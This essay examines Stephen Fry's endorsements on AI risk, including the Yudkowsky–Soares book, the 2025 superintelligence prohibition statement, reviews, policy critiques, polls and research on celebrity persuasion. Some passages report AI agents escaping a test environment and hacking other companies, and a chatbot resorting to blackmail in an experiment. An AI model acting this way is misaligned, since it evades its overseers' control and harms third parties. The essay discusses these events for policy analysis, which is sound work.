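The same five blurbs can be strong evidence for a book or evidence against it, so Soares's figure for the security professionals is more useful than any of the quotations, and it is a pity that the table was lost.

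The example generously assumes that celebrities are twice as likely to endorse a sound book as an unsound one. That may be fair if "sound" means well explained. But if it means technically correct, people who can't check are about equally likely to endorse either kind of book, and Fry's blurb is close to this case. Such an endorsement shouldn't change the odds that the book is correct, however few people the campaign approached.

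### What the reviewers said, and what the blurb leaves open

Only one major review seems to have mentioned Fry's praise, and it did so in passing. In the New Statesman, *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) described Yudkowsky as now "blurbed supportively by Stephen Fry and Grimes". Watkins's target was Yudkowsky, whom he did not consider a serious person. He called the book an attempt to "sane-wash" Yudkowsky for people who buy their reading at airports, by leaving out his more extreme opinions. An endorsement from someone as well loved as Fry would certainly help with that. But the book leaves out less than Watkins suggests, since it openly proposes military strikes to enforce a ban.

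Other reviewers ignored Fry. Transformer referred to "glowing testimonials" without saying whose. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus chose Tegmark's endorsement as his example of extravagant praise, and contrasted it with a newspaper's comparison of the book to Scientology.

The most useful criticism came from Collier, who shares many of the authors' worries. Her review for the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, concentrated on the book's claim that humanity gets only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe. She argued that this claim depends on a *fast takeoff*, a sudden jump from AI that is less capable than people to AI that far exceeds them. If progress is more gradual, researchers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems. By her account, the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never justifies it.

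According to Collier, Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, an essay by an alignment researcher, explains how that could be so by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers may know a great deal about spacecraft and still have only one chance to deflect it, because a failure would kill everyone. It argues that gradual progress would give people more practice on easier problems, but none on a system able to take over the world before the first one arrived. The essay adds that the book's authors deliberately wrote their fictional disaster around an AI that cannot improve itself much until it has won.

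Collier admitted in her reply that she had used too extreme a version of the idea, but she still thought the story depended on a sharp break between the dangerous AI and its predecessors. Other readers accused her of misreading details of the plot. Her better objection was that the authors had set out to prove that present plans cannot work but had shown only that they might fail. She would have agreed with a book that called the chance of everyone dying unacceptably high.

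The asteroid comparison is a good defence of the "one attempt" claim, but neither it nor Fry's praise for the parables shows that the attempt must fail, since practice on easier problems might be enough. The Spectator's reviewer, who had far less sympathy for the authors, also said that they skip over why safeguards would inevitably fail.

Both sides can cite events since the book's publication. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. Safeguards failed, and people survived to study the failures, which is roughly what Collier expects if progress is gradual. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that none of those agents was strong enough to take over the world, so none was the real test of their argument.

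## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and the role of celebrities

On 22 October 2025, a month after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute launched a call to prohibit superintelligence, and Fry was among the first to sign. The call was milder than what Yudkowsky and Soares had demanded. The institute had earlier helped Pindex make a video with Fry.

The Future of Life Institute's 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and when the plan has "strong public buy-in". It does not specify who would enforce the ban or judge whether the conditions had been met. A short preamble gives the purpose as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence,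 meaning that people with private doubts should learn that many others share them. The Statement had roughly a thousand signatures at its launch and later passed 71,000, of which 5,000 came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

Fry's lack of technical training matters less here than it did for the video, because an actor's opinion counts as much as anyone's towards public buy-in, even though only scientists can supply the scientific consensus. Famous people are also useful to a campaign that wants its support to be visible.

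In a comment published with his signature, Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and argued that people do not need it to get the most out of AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore made the same argument in their own comments. It is a fair answer to Nick Bostrom's point in the video that AI might prevent disasters. If narrower tools can cure the diseases, a ban on superintelligence gives up much less. Fry offered no evidence on whether they can, which is a technical question.

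Fry added that superintelligence would "by definition" produce "a power that we could neither understand nor control". This is mistaken, because the preamble defines superintelligence by how well it performs, which leaves open whether anyone can control it. If it were uncontrollable by definition, scientists could never agree that it was safe, and the prohibition would be permanent. Fry may well want a permanent prohibition, but the one in the statement he signed is conditional. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

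### How the organisers and the press used his name

The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is now dated March 2026, although reporters quoted from it on the day of the launch. The subheading names Fry next to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in a list that begins with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In the body, Bengio's comment comes first and Fry's second, ahead of those from Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who run the institute. Prince Harry's comment appears only among the extra quotations at the end, twice, in slightly different versions.

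This place is more prominent than the footnote where MIRI put Fry's praise for the book. The order also makes sense as an argument, since Bengio explains that scientists must first work out how to design systems that cannot harm people, and Fry then tells general readers that there is no need to take the risk.

Most headlines led with Prince Harry. Nolan (2025) reported the launch for Fortune in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* and closed with Fry's full comment. O'Brien's (2025) Associated Press story, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, included Fry in a list of actors and musicians. The Independent's headline, *The celebrities calling for a ban on AI superintelligence*, omitted the scientists, and Gizmodo called the signatories a "ragtag group of public figures".

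In the headline of PC Gamer's *One thing most of us seem to agree on*, the hardware writer Andy Edser paired Fry with Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to show how wide the agreement was. Edser found the list of signatories funny and imagined them at a dinner party, but he liked the proposal. He doubted that AI companies would take notice unless governments made them, and he did not expect governments to interfere with an investment boom.

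In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had asked companies to pause work on more powerful models for six months, but according to O'Brien, no major company did. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, was quietly setting up his own AI company at the time. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* likewise noted that the earlier letter had not changed the industry's pace.

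Tegmark does not seem to have expected the companies to listen either. He told O'Brien that he had written to the heads of the major American developers but did not expect any of them to sign, because competition made them feel unable to stop. He wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in. Famous signatories are more useful for creating a stigma than for persuading engineers, but the plan still depends on the governments that Edser doubted.

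### The dispute over the proposal

The serious criticism was about policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who signed the Statement, set out much of the argument in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The main critic was Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called the Statement counterproductive and silly.

Ball argued that the Statement is pleasant to sign only because it leaves out enforcement. If one country stops, others can carry on, so a real prohibition needs a global body strong enough to hold everyone back. He thought such a body would have almost unchecked power, which he feared more than the problem it was supposed to solve. He also disliked the conditions, because he could not see how a lot of today's research could continue if developers had to show that superintelligence was safe before building it. He said he would have kept quiet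 if the Statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. That surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI forecaster, who had assumed that the organisers added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz replied that the proposed prohibition does not cover ordinary AI. He also pointed out that Krishnan did not expect even human-level AI any time soon, so by Krishnan's own forecast the prohibition would delay very little for years.

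The blogger Scott Alexander defended the Statement as a declaration of values. He argued that people can first establish that they care about something and then work out specific plans, and he asked why even the enforcement Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to police.

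Ball is right about that, and the difference matters more than Mowshowitz allowed. A law against child labour still does some good when it is enforced late, because an inspector who finds a ten-year-old in a factory can send the child home. The Statement defines superintelligence by what it can do, so an inspector who waits for proof must wait until it exists, which is too late if the signatories are right about the danger. A workable ban would therefore have to act earlier, by limiting chips or training runs, and would also block some harmless research. Yudkowsky and Soares had proposed such limits, backed by the threat of force, in the book that Fry endorsed, but probably few of the Statement's signatories would have endorsed those.

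None of this makes it wrong to sign the Statement, because people can agree that an outcome is unacceptable before they agree on how to prevent it. Ball prefers practical, incremental improvements, which are compatible with the Statement. Mowshowitz also supports them but doubts that they will be enough.

A reader commenting under Mowshowitz's essay asked whether any technology, from fire to the printing press to the car, had ever met the two conditions. Medicines come fairly close to the first, since manufacturers must satisfy regulators that a drug is safe before selling it. The second condition, public support, is harder to defend because nobody has said how much would be enough.

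### Did anyone object to the celebrities?

Ball and Krishnan argued against the proposal, and their recorded objections do not concern Fry or the other entertainers. No prominent critic seems to have attacked Fry for signing. Criticism of the signatories went little further than the jokes about ragtag groups and dinner parties.

Signatories of the 2023 letters faced much harsher criticism. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI, recounts that detractors accused some of them of trying to shut out competitors for profit, and others of ignoring humanitarian and environmental harms that were already happening. Some researchers pointed out that several signatories ran AI companies and could have paused whenever they liked. These complaints do not fit Fry well, since he has no AI laboratory to protect and had called misuse by people the more urgent problem at King's. But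 his signature also commits him to very little, because he has no AI work of his own to pause.

On 8 January 2026 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, debated how to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, nobody mentioned Fry or any other entertainer who signed the Statement. Peers cited the head of MI5, the domestic security service, whose warning about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" had prompted the debate. They also cited Hinton, Bengio and Russell, and several quoted people who run AI companies. Baroness Cass said, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried". Lord Goldsmith said that signatories of the 2023 letters, among them Sam Altman and Musk, could not be "dismissed as Luddites or technophobes".

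Lord Fairfax, who opened the debate, asked the government to champion an international ban on superintelligence. His references to the arts were to Dylan Thomas, W. B. Yeats and the film *Ex Machina*. The minister, Lord Leong, promised research and international cooperation, and said that most AI should be regulated where people use it.

Baroness Harding made the best case for hearing from people who are not engineers. She recalled the inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock in the 1980s, which settled what British scientists should be allowed to do with human embryos. Its 14-day limit on embryo research has lasted 40 years. Harding wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to do something similar for AI. But members of such an inquiry have to hear evidence and defend detailed rules, which signatories do not.

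### Do famous voices change opinion?

Tegmark told O'Brien that the debate used to be "the nerds versus the nerds" and that criticism of AI had now gone "very mainstream". The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that organised one of the 2023 letters, wrote in its newsletter that the range of signatories showed that opinion had changed. The range of signatories is weak evidence of that, for much the same reasons as the book's endorsements were.

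The institute also published a poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The polling firm's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that 30 per cent chose "never", so nearly half of the 64 per cent wanted a stricter rule than the Statement's. On another question, 73 per cent favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development.

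In the press release, Tegmark summarised these results as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent from 100, which counts undecided people as opponents of a race, along with the roughly 11 per cent who would have left superhuman AI to normal business processes. The 64 per cent figure is a better guide, and it is still a majority. Respondents had read a description of superhuman AI, including its claimed benefits and dangers, so the poll measures opinion after a short briefing.

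The earlier poll cannot measure how Fry or Prince Harry affected opinion, because its interviews ended on 5 October, 17 days before the launch. A later poll alone could not isolate their effect either, because other events between polls may also change opinion. In October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a poll of 2,140 American adults in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent thought it too slow. Those who thought it too fast included 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. The earlier poll also produced a figure of 64 per cent, but this is a coincidence. The two polls asked different questions, so they do not show that opinion stayed the same for a year. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that by then even leaders of the companies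 building the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown.

A *messenger effect* is a change in a message's persuasiveness caused by who delivers it. To measure one, researchers could give randomly assigned groups the same warning about superintelligence, attributed to Fry, Bengio or no one, and compare the groups' views afterwards. No published study seems to have done this with a celebrity and the risk of losing control of AI. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) used a similar design, randomly varying both the source and the content of messages in a representative American survey, but the messages were about racial bias, jobs and the social effects of language models.

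*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent after a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. Views changed most among people who knew least about the subject beforehand. This suggests that a public talk can change minds, at least briefly and among people who choose to attend. But the study did not compare different speakers giving the same talk, so the speaker's effect is unknown.

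*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the most direct test of famous names. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts to focus groups of conservatives and liberals and recorded their reactions as they listened. The first script cited Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei in support of its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the three men with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment and hacked others, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The new script was much more persuasive, and listeners who had thought the danger far-fetched began to take it seriously.

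Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the text between rounds, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it is not encouraging for celebrity campaigners, because even men who run AI companies, who have far more claim to know the subject than Fry, were less persuasive than a real event.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argued that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action, but that concern rises when people hear about risks to jobs, relationships and mental health.

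### What Oprah Winfrey did for Barack Obama

Good evidence that a celebrity can change what people do comes from outside AI. Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, studied the talk-show host Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama before the 2008 Democratic primaries. They used subscriptions to her magazine to measure her popularity in each county and tested whether Obama did better where subscriptions were higher, after allowing for race, gender, income and other factors. In states with primary elections, a 10 per cent increase in circulation was associated with an extra 0.34 percentage points of the vote for Obama. They estimated that the endorsement gained him 1,015,559 votes in total, more than the gap between him and Hillary Clinton in their sample.

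Winfrey's readers might have liked Obama anyway, so Garthwaite and Moore checked whether her magazine's circulation also predicted results that her endorsement could not have influenced, including Obama's vote in the 2004 Illinois Senate primary and the Democratic vote in earlier Senate elections. They found that it did not. Readers of similar magazines, if anything, leaned away from Obama, and after the endorsement, donations to him grew more in counties where Winfrey's magazine sold well. The study is careful but not a randomised experiment, and CBS News reported that some economists were unimpressed. The finding that she helped Obama is more reliable than the estimate of how many votes she won him.

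Fry's effect is probably smaller than Winfrey's. She had never endorsed a candidate before, so her choice was news, while Fry had been warning about AI for years. Voters also had a simple way to follow her advice. The Statement is entirely about policy, whereas Garthwaite said in comments published by Northwestern University in 2024 that the 2008 contest had been less about policy than about who the two candidates were. KQED cites a 2010 study in which endorsements by two other celebrities, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie, did not help candidates.

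Endorsements can also backfire. Garthwaite and Moore describe a field experiment in Pennsylvania in which Republicans became less likely to vote for two candidates after learning that a liberal group supported them. This is a good reason to list Bannon alongside Fry, since a reader who distrusts one may trust the other. Including both may also help keep AI from becoming a party issue. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in three countries and concludes that politicising AI makes it harder to mobilise people.

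Winfrey's book club may be a better comparison for what Fry can do. *Anna Karenina* sold about 12,000 copies in the 12 weeks before she chose it and 643,000 in the 12 weeks after. She only had to get people to open the book, not convince them of a disputed claim about Tolstoy. Bryson Gillette found that Americans get much of their information about AI from social media and the news but most trust university researchers and international bodies for guidance on its safety. An actor can bring an audience to those researchers without being an authority himself.

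### Video creators and people who quit

AI-safety groups also pay video creators to reach a larger audience. One such group is ControlAI, a British non-profit that helped Lord Fairfax prepare his speech. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration received 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

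These figures measure reach and don't show whether viewers changed their minds. Sponsorship also makes it harder to tell what a presenter believes. Hank Green, whose programme ControlAI sponsored, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the other side seriously and had interviewed people with a range of views. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit focused on fairness and accountability in AI, complained that funding for rival camps had polarised the field. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology.

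Video creators are also tempted to choose whichever title gets the most clicks. Pindex faced this temptation with Fry's video, which had "70 per cent" in its title. Drew Spartz, another YouTube creator, had a failing video about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deeper in the research paper, and the video then reached 10 million views.

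Insiders can get attention without celebrity backing. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. That month the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, described a surge of public attention to the risk. Coxon had given up a job at one of the companies he criticised and had seen its work firsthand, so his warning involved more personal sacrifice than Fry's signature and was better informed. But he resigned only weeks after the Hugging Face incident became widely known, and an audience that had just heard about an escaped AI may have been unusually ready to listen.
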